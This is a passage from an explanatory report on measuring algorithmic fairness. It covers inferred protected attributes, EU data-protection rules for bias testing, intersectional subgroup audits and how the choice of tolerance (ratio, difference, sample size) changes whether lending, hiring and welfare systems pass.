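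More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxy information alone generally cannot identify the true gap. In the second row of the table, the auditor sees only that the lender approved 81% of applicants in one neighbourhood and 26% in the other. Given the make-up of the two neighbourhoods, group X's approval rate could be anywhere from 5 points below group Y's to 85 points above it. A large gap estimated from inferred race is therefore a reason to investigate, but such estimates are poor evidence that a system meets a tolerance of a few points.

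### Hiding the attribute from the model

Some operators leave the attribute out of the model to try to prevent discrimination. This can make discrimination worse if the other inputs predict outcomes differently for different groups. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* gives an example in which women with three years of work experience repay loans as reliably as men with five. Men make up about 80% of past borrowers, so a model without gender as an input learns mostly from them. It therefore applies the five-year threshold to everyone and rejects women who would have repaid.

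The example illustrates research in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models on data from the lender Home Credit and simulated three kinds of law: one that lets lenders use gender, one that lets them collect it but not use it in decisions, and one that forbids both. They measured discrimination by comparing the share of approved men and approved women who deserved approval. Removing gender increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. Such a ratio can look dramatic when the original gap is small, and the result comes from one lender's data.

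Kelley and colleagues also tried working around the ban. A second model, trained where the law allowed gender data, predicted applicants' gender with up to 91% accuracy, and using these predictions removed almost 70% of the discrimination. Where the law allows lenders to collect gender but not to use it in decisions, they could rebalance the training data to include more women or fewer men. This generally helped women but also led the model to approve some men who were bad risks.

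Excluding a protected attribute from a model doesn't always hurt the group that the law is meant to protect. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 US personal loans from a lender whose model used neither race nor gender. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The lender's profits fitted this pattern. It earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that women were paying too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups.

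Adding race and gender to the model corrected its risk estimates but barely improved its overall accuracy. Women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 points, while Black applicants' approval rate would fall by 3 points and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. Prices would match risk more closely, but an operator that cared about Black applicants' access to credit might reasonably reject the change. The researchers had to infer race with BISG and gender from first names, so the true differences could be larger.

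In medicine, the direction of an error can matter more than its size. Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine in the blood, and a widely used equation raised the estimate by 16% for Black patients. This could make their disease look milder and delay their listing for a transplant. In 2021 the nephrologist Lesley Inker and colleagues published a version without race. Compared with direct measurements, the old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new equation underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Removing race widened the difference between the groups' errors from 3.2 units to 7.5. But Black patients now tended to look sicker than they were, which can bring earlier treatment, though it can also rule them out for some drugs or as kidney donors. Adding a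 second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups.

Whether withholding a protected attribute from a model does harm depends on the data. Amir Haeri and Zweig suggest in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification* that developers check, before training, whether the inputs follow different patterns in each group. In their invented hiring example, the best women stand out by their grades and the best men by their experience. A model trained mostly on men, and not given applicants' gender, classifies 97% of men correctly but only 64% of women.

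### Reasons not to record it

An operator can hide an attribute from its model and still record it for testing, but people have good reasons to object to the recording itself. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. A list of benefit claimants' religion or sexual orientation could leak today, or a later government could use it for another purpose. Some people do not recognise themselves in the categories offered, or think that their ethnicity is none of a lender's business. If they decline to answer, an operator can still use BISG to estimate their probable ethnicity without their consent.

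Collecting the data also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Simson, Fabris and Kern found information on disability or health in three of the 36 datasets they reviewed, but none of the experiments used it as a protected attribute.

These objections apply most strongly to adding the attribute to every case file. An operator could instead survey a sample of people, keep the answers from the staff who make decisions, and delete them after the test. With 1,000 people per group and selection rates near 25%, the margin of error on the gap would be about four points either way. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 15 points, but not to show that a system meets a tolerance of five. Refusals could still bias the result, as in the example of groups F and G.

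### The EU's rule on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so operators can usually test for disparities between those groups under the ordinary rules. Operators cannot reliably avoid the ban by inferring the sensitive attributes, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban can also cover data that reveal them indirectly.

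Non-discrimination law and data protection law therefore conflict, a problem van Bekkum (2024) examines in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally addressed this conflict by letting providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Providers develop a system or put it on the market. The article did not give the same permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system.

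The European Commission then proposed to extend the permission to more organisations and to relax its central test from "strict necessity" to "necessity". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked to keep the strict test, according to the National Law Review. The legislators accepted the extension but restored strict necessity, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

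The outcome is Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act in place of Article 10(5), with effect from 27 July 2026. It covers the providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. They may process special categories of data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Outside the work of high-risk providers, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article must meet six conditions:

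- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
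- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

A welfare office that buys a model from a supplier can therefore now test it by ethnicity itself. On a plain reading, however, it could not share the data with outside researchers for a second opinion. It would also have to delete the data after correcting a bias, and collect them again to check a retrained model.

Article 4a doesn't require the welfare office to run the test. The new permission for deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for it from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

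## Groups that the constraint does not check

A fairness constraint compares only the groups on its list, so a system can pass and still treat other groups badly. The system may pass on sex and on race separately but fail for Black women. A mitigation may also close the gap on a listed attribute while widening the gap on one that nobody checks.

### Combinations of attributes

The best-known legal example, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, is much older than fairness constraints. Crenshaw (1989) described the case in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. Five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it laid off workers by seniority in a later recession, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job.

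The court refused to let the women sue on behalf of Black women in particular, rather than Black people or women in general. According to *Intersectionality*, a later account of the case, the judges saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women in the years when it hired no Black women. They thought the race claim belonged in another lawsuit, whose plaintiffs included Black men. They also worried that accepting combined claims would let people create new protected groups without limit. Crenshaw used the word "intersectionality" for the kind of disadvantage that a court misses when it considers race and sex separately.

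Software can produce the same pattern. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a system that selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, the selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

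A system can show no gap in separate audits by race and by sex, yet still have one for a subgroup defined by both, such as Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it.

Language models have shown a milder version. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomised qualifications and names chosen to signal sex and race. The scores below are for GPT-3.5 Turbo and come from the researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They are relative to white men, on a 100-point scale, and the averages assume equal numbers of men and women.

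| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.038 |
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.112 |

Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, and Black women scored 0.16 points above white women, but a check by race alone would show a gap of only 0.07 points.

These differences are small. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80 (about 35% of applicants), Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, and Black women's would be 1.7 points higher. The widest gap, about three points, would be within a five-point tolerance. Checking combinations of attributes would have revealed the pattern, but the model would still have passed.

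All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores, but developers have since replaced all five models. Other experiments from the same year had conflicting results on race. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan found that some systems discriminated especially against Black men. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect that developers' attempts to correct bias caused this.

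Evidence from deployed systems is rarer, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that averages can hide disparities in a similar way. The study analysed about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Across all jobs, pymetrics' models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning sign. But in 10.6% of positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The study split the results by job rather than by a second protected attribute, but with either split, an average can hide a group's unfavourable results by combining them with favourable ones.

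### Subgroup fairness and small groups

The obvious remedy is to check the combinations too. An operator cannot check every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect system is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the check to subgroups that a rule can define using protected attributes, such as "female and over 60". Their constraint for selection rates is:

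(subgroup's share of the population) × |overall selection rate − subgroup's selection rate| ≤ γ

Here γ (gamma) is the tolerance. The constraint compares the subgroup's rate with the overall rate, which includes the subgroup, not with another group's rate. A second version compares false positive rates, and its first factor is the share of the population who are in the subgroup and should not be flagged.

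The first factor, the subgroup's share of the population, makes a large difference. Suppose a welfare office flags 20% of its 100,000 applicants but 60% of a subgroup of 1,000. The gap is 40 percentage points, and the subgroup is 1% of applicants, so the violation is 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004. The office flagged 400 more people in the subgroup than it would have at the overall rate, which is 0.4% of all applicants. A gap of 0.8 points for half the applicants would produce the same figure.

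With a tolerance of 0.005, the constraint would permit these gaps:

| Subgroup's share of the population | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5% or less | Any gap |

The office therefore passes. It would also pass if it flagged every member of a subgroup that made up 0.5% of applicants.

Kearns and colleagues justify the weighting by arguing that nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate reliably. But the weighting allows large gaps even when there is plenty of data. For a subgroup of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a rate of 60% is about three points, so chance cannot explain a 40-point gap. In a national system with 10 million applicants, the same 1% would be 100,000 people, and the violation would still be 0.004. An operator worried about noise could instead test whether each gap is larger than chance would produce, then apply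 the same tolerance to every subgroup large enough to measure. Some audit laws let operators leave small groups out, as a later section explains.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

The judges in *DeGraffenreid* were right that combinations multiply quickly. Nine attributes with two values each produce 512 subgroups if every subgroup must specify all nine, and 19,682 if subgroups may leave some unspecified. A computer can check all of these, but 30 such attributes produce over 200 trillion by the second count.

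The amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of subgroups, roughly in line with the number of attributes, partly because the constraint gives small subgroups little weight. The difficulty is finding a mistreated subgroup among so many. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning, finding a rule that predicts the system's decisions from protected attributes. The two are linked because, if a system treats a subgroup unusually, knowing whether a person belongs to it helps to predict the decision. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always find such a rule, even if the rule is only a list of attributes joined by "and".

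That result is about the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often find good rules in real data, and an auditor can use them to search for badly treated subgroups. The auditor can directly check any subgroup the search finds, but a badly treated subgroup may still exist even if the search finds none.

To train a fairer model, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, a Learner and an Auditor:

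1. The Learner trains a model.
2. The Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation and attaches a penalty to it.
3. The Learner trains another model, this time minimising its errors plus the penalties.
4. The two repeat this many times, and the final system chooses at random among the Learner's models for each decision.

Agarwal and colleagues, whose method compares each group with the overall average, had already used a similar game for a short list of groups. Their version keeps a separate penalty for every group, which is impractical for trillions of groups. In the new version, the Auditor has to identify only the worst subgroup each round.

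Kearns and colleagues proved that one form of the game gets close to the most accurate fair system in a reasonable number of rounds, provided both programs can solve their search problems. They tested a simpler form, with weaker guarantees, on data about crime in US communities. It roughly equalised false positive rates across subgroups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes, and the resulting system still made useful predictions. One drawback is that the system chooses among models at random, so two people with identical records can receive different decisions.

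### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, a related approach that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2017, corrects the scores instead of the decisions. It requires scores to be calibrated within every subgroup that a chosen set of rules can define, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance in each subgroup.

A lender's scores can be right on average for women, Black people and older people but still systematically overestimate the risk of older Black women. Multicalibration prevents such errors, but like ordinary calibration, it generally doesn't equalise selection rates or false positive rates between subgroups that default at different rates. It also matches scores to recorded outcomes, so if a welfare office has found more of one subgroup's errors because it investigated that subgroup more thoroughly, the scores will overstate that subgroup's relative risk.

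*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the technique that Meta has applied to hundreds of its models. Engineers list the features that matter, such as age and country, but need not define subgroups. The method then trains decision trees to predict where the original model's scores are wrong, adjusts the scores, and repeats until further changes stop helping on held-out data.

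The method is also stricter with small groups than the constraint above is. Under the simplest version of multicalibration, the error allowed for a group that makes up 1% of the population is 100 times the error allowed for the whole population. Under the scale that Tax and colleagues use, it is only about ten times as large, because the allowed error shrinks at the same rate as random error as a group grows.

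In Meta's own tests on more than 120 of its models, the method improved a standard measure of prediction error for 88.7% of them and a measure of calibration for 86.0%. These results concern the quality of predictions and don't show whether any demographic group received better decisions.

### Two patterns with the same gap

Even a direct comparison of subgroups can leave out something that matters in a case like *DeGraffenreid*. Suppose the four subgroups are equally large, and two lenders approve applicants at these rates:

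| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Lender 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Both lenders have a gap of 10 points by sex, 10 points by race, and 20 points between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups. At the first lender, women are 10 points worse off than men of the same race, and Black applicants are 10 points worse off than white applicants of the same sex, so Black women are 20 points worse off than white men. At the second, white women and Black men do as well as white men, and only Black women are worse off, by 20 points.

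An auditor can tell the two lenders apart by calculating the interaction, which is the approval rate for Black women, minus the rates for white women and Black men, plus the rate for white men. This is 40 − 50 − 50 + 60 = 0 for the first lender and 40 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −20 for the second.

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether existing subgroup metrics distinguish a pure interaction between two attributes from two separate biases added together. They generated synthetic loan data with different kinds of bias, using two attributes with two values each. The metrics rose as either kind of bias grew stronger, but they responded less to a pure interaction, and the same score could come from either pattern.

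The finding of a weaker response is less certain than the finding that the patterns were not distinguished, because the researchers chose how strong to make each bias, and other settings might have changed the ranking. Their "interaction only" data also resemble the second lender, where women as a whole and Black people as a whole still do worse. This does not match their own definition of purely intersectional discrimination, under which no attribute would show a gap by itself, as in the example from Kearns and colleagues.

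The distinction still affects how each lender could fix the problem. The first lender might reduce both gaps by removing a rule that disadvantages women and another that disadvantages Black applicants. The second would have to find out what happens to Black women in particular. A lender can show which case applies by publishing all four rates, but not by publishing a single "intersectional fairness score".

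### When a correction worsens another gap

A mitigation changes decisions about individual people, and each of them belongs to groups other than the one the operator had in mind. Consider a welfare office that checks its false positive share by ethnicity but not by parenthood. It has 100 applicants in each of four subgroups. These invented figures show how many it wrongly flags before and after a mitigation:

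| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, not parents | 24 | 10 |
| Group A, parents | 26 | 20 |
| Group B, not parents | 9 | 10 |
| Group B, parents | 11 | 20 |
| **Gap between A and B** | **15 points** | **0 points** |
| **Gap between parents and others** | **2 points** | **10 points** |

Before the mitigation, the office wrongly flagged 25% of applicants in group A (50 of 200) and 10% in group B (20 of 200). Afterwards it wrongly flags 15% of each group and can report that it has removed the gap between them. But it now wrongly flags 20% of parents and 10% of everyone else, compared with 18.5% and 16.5% before.

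The new system wrongly flags 60 people instead of 70, and the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups has fallen from 17 points to 10. But nearly all the harm from the change falls on parents in group B, whose risk of being wrongly flagged has almost doubled. With a five-point tolerance on both ethnicity and parenthood, the old system would fail on ethnicity and the new one on parenthood. The gap for parents also widened in Amsterdam's welfare screening model, which a later section covers.

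*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such side effects occur. The researchers applied 11 mitigation methods to five public datasets covering income, reoffending, credit card default and healthcare use. Each dataset had two protected attributes, sex and race or sex and age. The researchers corrected for one attribute and measured how fairness changed for the other, using four types of model and three fairness metrics. This gave 120 scenarios per method, each averaged over 20 runs.

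The gap on the other attribute widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. These figures count any increase, however small. A method with no real effect on the second attribute would still widen its gap about half the time by chance, so 57.5% is less alarming than it sounds. The increase was both large and statistically significant in 29.1% of scenarios, and here the methods differed enormously:

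| Method | Other gap widened | Widened by a large, significant amount | Subgroup gap narrowed when correcting both attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training data | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Adding synthetic training cases (Fair-SMOTE) | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Changing the training objective (META) | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% |
| Changing uncertain decisions (ROC) | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
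| Adjusting outputs to equalise error rates (EOP) | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% |
| Average of all 11 methods | 57.5% | 29.1% | 63.6% |

The ROC method can cause this damage. It decides cases close to the operating threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. Suppose an operator uses it to help women in a system that also favours white applicants. White women and non-white men are often near the threshold because each group has one favoured characteristic and one disfavoured one. The method therefore approves more white women and rejects more non-white men, which widens the gap by race.

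Chen and colleagues also suggest, on thin evidence, that side effects are rarer when the same people tend to be advantaged on both attributes. This makes sense in principle, since helping one disadvantaged group would then help the other. But the correlations between attributes in their data were all close to zero, and two editions of the same US health survey had nearly identical correlations but quite different rates of side effects.

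Operators can avoid the problem by correcting for both attributes at once, with little further loss of accuracy. Compared with the uncorrected models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.1% when the methods corrected for one attribute and 2.4% when they corrected for two. The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell by 0.8% and 1.7%, respectively. Accuracy can stay high despite such losses when one outcome is rare. In the healthcare data, for example, a model that predicted low use for everybody would be about 83% accurate.

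The choice of method mattered more than the number of attributes. Reweighting for both attributes reduced accuracy by 0.2% and slightly improved the F1 score. The META method reduced accuracy by 9.4% and usually widened the gap between subgroups.

These experiments used standard research datasets and covered only sex, race and age. An operator can't assume reweighting would be equally harmless for disability or parenthood in its own data. But it can test for side effects before deployment if it has recorded the second attribute.

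### Small classes in England's 2020 exam grades

Special treatment for small groups can also favour people who share a characteristic that is not on any list of protected attributes. Critics said this happened in England in 2020, after the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the regulator replaced the exams. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject. A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades at each school from its past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. The ranking determined which students' grades moved up or down to fit the prediction.

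The model could not make reliable predictions for very small classes. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and past students, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades. Those grades were generous, and using them for everyone would have raised the share of A-level grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Students in small classes therefore benefited more from generous grading, and Ofqual acknowledged that this made results in some subjects much higher. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so critics argued that the exception favoured their students.

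Ofqual's equality analysis compared demographic and socio-economic groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. A separate annex, *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), reported that the model's adjustments to teachers' grades were of similar size for richer and poorer students. The adjustments were larger for richer students at the top grades, A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. This contradicts the claim that the model marked down poorer students more at every grade.

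However, the analysis only compared the effects of the new process with patterns in earlier years. FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* reports that the model's grades would have preserved those patterns more closely than teachers' grades did. A process that reproduced existing inequalities exactly would pass such a test. The test also could not show whether the model was fair to unusually strong students at schools with weak past results, because those students are not a demographic group.

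After protests, the government stopped using the model as the sole basis for grades. Students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

Later analyses partly support the critics, but they do not single out the small-class rule as the cause. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that grades rose slightly more at independent schools than elsewhere, and that teachers gave marginally higher grades to small classes. That generosity came from the teachers, although the rule preserved more of it. Schools Week's *Exams 2020* reports that about 6,300 GCSE entries, mostly from independent schools, may have received grades that were too high. The effect was equally noticeable in the teachers' grades and the model's. These students had low earlier results and no recorded socio-economic status,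 so a comparison of richer and poorer students could not have placed them in either group.

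## What a tolerance permits

After choosing the attributes, groups and metric, an operator has to decide how large a gap it will accept. A figure such as "five percentage points" or "four-fifths" is only part of that decision, because the same approval rates can pass or fail depending on whether the operator uses the difference between them or their ratio, whether it counts approvals or rejections, what it compares each group with, and how it allows for chance.

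### Ratio or difference

A ratio test divides the lower rate by the higher one. The usual minimum is 0.8, which began as a rule of thumb in US employment regulation. A difference test subtracts one rate from the other, and researchers often set the limit at five percentage points. The first two pairs of approval rates below are invented, and the other two come from Raghavan and Kim (2024), *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

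| Approval rates | Ratio | Minimum of 0.8 | Difference | Limit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | Pass | 10 points | Fail |
| 6% and 4% | 0.67 | Fail | 2 points | Pass |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | Pass | 17 points | Fail |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | Fail | 0.5 points | Pass |

A minimum ratio of 0.8 allows a gap of up to a fifth of the higher rate. That is 10 percentage points if the higher rate is 50%, but only one point if it is 5%. A five-point limit allows the same gap as the ratio when the higher rate is 25%. It is stricter than the ratio above that rate and looser below it.

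Raghavan and Kim doubt that the ratio identifies the worse of their two examples. Of every 1,000 Black applicants, the very selective employer hires five fewer than it would at the white rate and the less selective one hires 170 fewer, but only the very selective employer fails the ratio test.

The difference test has the opposite weakness, because a system can never fail a five-point limit if every group's rate is below 5%. Suppose a system wrongly flags 4% of one group and 0.4% of another for arrest. The gap is 3.6 points, so the system passes, although people in the first group face ten times the risk. The ratio is more informative for rare and serious harms, but less stable. If a system wrongly flags two people in one group of 1,000 and one in another, one more error in the second group would change the ratio from 0.5 to 1.

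The law gives little guidance on which measure to choose. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) discusses an attempt to match legal systems to measures. The attempt linked UK law to the difference, the EU's Court of Justice to the ratio of risks and US law to selection rates, but its conclusion paired the European and American systems with different measures from these. An operator can avoid the choice by requiring both tests, in which case all four pairs in the table fail.

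### Approvals or rejections

Approval rates of 6% and 4% correspond to rejection rates of 94% and 96%. The ratio of the rejection rates is 0.98, so a lender that fails the ratio test on approvals passes it on rejections with the same decisions. The reverse happens with approval rates of 90% and 73%, which have a ratio of 0.81. The rejection rates are 10% and 27%, and their ratio is only 0.37. The difference in percentage points is the same for approvals and rejections.

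This matters most for systems that flag people for something unpleasant. If a welfare office flags fewer than 20% of every group, it leaves more than 80% of every group alone, so the ratio between two groups' unflagged rates can't fall below 0.8. The office could flag 19% of one group and 1% of another and still pass a test with a 0.8 threshold. A ratio test on a rare harm therefore has to compare the rates at which groups are harmed.

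In *Brief of James P. Scanlan as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, Scanlan (2014) showed that the two ratios also tend to move in opposite directions when an operator relaxes its standards. Scanlan, a lawyer, wrote the brief for a US Supreme Court case about housing discrimination. In his example, the test scores of two groups follow bell curves with averages half a standard deviation apart. Each ratio below is the smaller rate divided by the larger.

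| | Higher pass mark | Lower pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates | 80% and 63% | 95% and 87% |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Failure rates | 20% and 37% | 5% and 13% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Difference | 17 points | 8 points |
| Odds ratio | 2.35 | 2.84 |

Lowering the pass mark moves the ratio of the groups' pass rates from just under four-fifths to well above it, but makes the disparity in their failure rates worse. The odds ratio, which compares the number of passes per failure in each group, also shows a larger disparity, and it doesn't depend on which outcome the examiner counts. Scanlan argued that US regulators had urged lenders to relax their standards while judging them on the ratio of rejections, which relaxing standards can make worse.

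He concluded that all four measures are unsound, because the distance between the groups' scores never changed, and he would estimate that distance instead. His arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the goal is to learn how strongly some underlying cause separates the groups. An operator usually wants to know what its decisions do to people. Lowering the pass mark cuts the second group's extra failures from 17 to 8 per 100 people, which is a real improvement even though the scores are as far apart as before.

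### Compared with whom

Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source toolkit, notes that when the tolerance is zero, requiring groups to match each other is equivalent to requiring each group to match the overall average. If the operator allows any gap, the two requirements can give different results.

Several toolkits include Agarwal and colleagues' method, which compares each group with the average. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents the version in AIF360, another open-source toolkit, and warns that two groups can differ by up to twice the "difference bound" the user enters.

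The sizes of the groups determine how much of that doubling is possible, because the average is closer to a larger group's rate. With a limit of five points from the average, two equal groups can be 10 points apart. If one of the two is only 10% of applicants, they can be at most about 5.6 points apart. But two small groups can still be 10 points apart if a large third group's rate is between theirs. Suppose a lender approves 50% of a group that makes up 80% of applicants, 55% of a second group and 45% of a third, each 10% of applicants. The average is 50%, and every group is within five points of it.

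Fairlearn offers both calculations. Its default is the largest gap between any two groups, which is 10 points in the example. An alternative setting gives the largest gap between any group and the overall figure, which is five points. If an audit report lists only "maximum difference: 5 points", readers can't tell which calculation the auditor used.

### Size and certainty

All of these calculations treat the measured rates as exact. In practice an operator sees a limited number of cases, and some of the gap may be luck. Approval rates of 50% and 40% mean very different things in a small sample and a large one:

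| People per group | Approved | Measured gap | 95% confidence interval | Chance of so large a gap if the true rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 and 20 | 10 points | −9 to 29 points | About 31% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 and 2,000 | 10 points | 8 to 12 points | Far below one in a billion |

The gap only reaches the usual 5% significance level at about 190 people per group. A pass mark of 0.8 does not account for sample size. If a lender approves half of each group, and an auditor samples 50 people from each, the ratio of approval rates will fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.75, the lender will still pass more than a third of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found both kinds of error to be common when people apply the rule to samples.

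Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the smaller firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, the result would reverse, and the firm would fail for discriminating against men. Raghavan and Kim rightly consider the larger firm's gap more meaningful, but even that gap would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

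Replacing the tolerance with a significance test would create a different problem, because the result would depend on the amount of data. With 100,000 people per group, approval rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, though few people would think the gap justifies a lawsuit, while with 50 people per group, a gap of 10 points is not significant. An operator could therefore pass the test by collecting little data. The result also depends on how selective the system is. Raghavan and Kim point out that it takes less data to detect a gap between 0.1% and 5.1% than one between 50% and 55%, although both gaps are five points. By a rough calculation, it takes about a tenth as much.

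A better approach is to compare the whole confidence interval with the tolerance. The system passes if the interval lies entirely inside the limit, fails if it lies entirely outside, and is otherwise undecided. With a five-point limit, the larger sample in the table fails and the smaller one is undecided. When approval rates are near 50%, an operator that measures a gap of three points needs about 4,800 people per group to show that the true gap is under five points. Many operators will never have that many people in their smaller groups, and they should report the result as undecided instead of as a pass.

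### How the permitted gap becomes the actual one

A tolerance is a maximum, so one might expect most systems to end up well inside it. Systems trained for accuracy usually don't. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, worked out what the most accurate classifier looks like under a limit on the gap. For a lender, their result works like this:

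1. With no constraint, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone who is more likely than not to repay.
2. If this produces too large a gap, the lender can shift the groups' thresholds, approving more people in one group or fewer in the other.
3. The further the thresholds move, the smaller the gap becomes and the more mistakes the lender makes.
4. The most accurate rule that meets the limit therefore stops moving as soon as it gets there.

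If the original gap is 20 points and the limit is five, the best-scoring model that meets the limit has a gap of five. The gap is smaller than the limit only if it would have been smaller without one. This result assumes that the lender knows each person's true chance of repaying, but real models behave similarly, as the experiments below show.

Zeng and colleagues also proved that each further cut in the gap costs at least as much accuracy as the one before. Suppose a lender approves 50% of group X and 30% of group Y, with 1,000 applicants in each, and closes the gap by approving more people in Y. It starts with those who only just missed out, and these are nearly coin-flips. Later ones are worse risks. With invented repayment chances, the costs might be:

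| Gap falls from | Average chance of repayment among the next 50 people approved | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 15 points | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| 15 to 10 points | 42.5% | 7.5 |
| 10 to 5 points | 37.5% | 12.5 |
| 5 to 0 points | 32.5% | 17.5 |

Closing the last quarter of the gap accounts for 44% of the performance lost in closing all of it. This is the best argument for allowing a tolerance, and it also explains why a model's remaining gap will be as large as the tolerance allows.

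A model right at its limit will often fail when tested on new people, because chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it. An operator that wants to keep the gap under five points should train to a tighter limit, such as three.

Raghavan and Kim raise a broader worry about using these tests as targets. They describe developers who check a hiring model for gaps, remove the inputs that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The model can then pass without anyone having asked why the gap arose. A developer can also pick a cut-off score at which two groups have similar selection rates, even though one group ranks much lower among those selected. If the employer then interviews people in order of score, the disparity returns at that stage.

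Gaps between groups can compound across stages even when each stage is within tolerance. An employer might use a CV screen, a test and an interview, and pass 50% of one group and 40% of another at each. Every stage meets the minimum ratio of 0.8, but 12.5% of the first group get the job and only 6.4% of the second, a ratio of 0.51.

### On whom the slack falls

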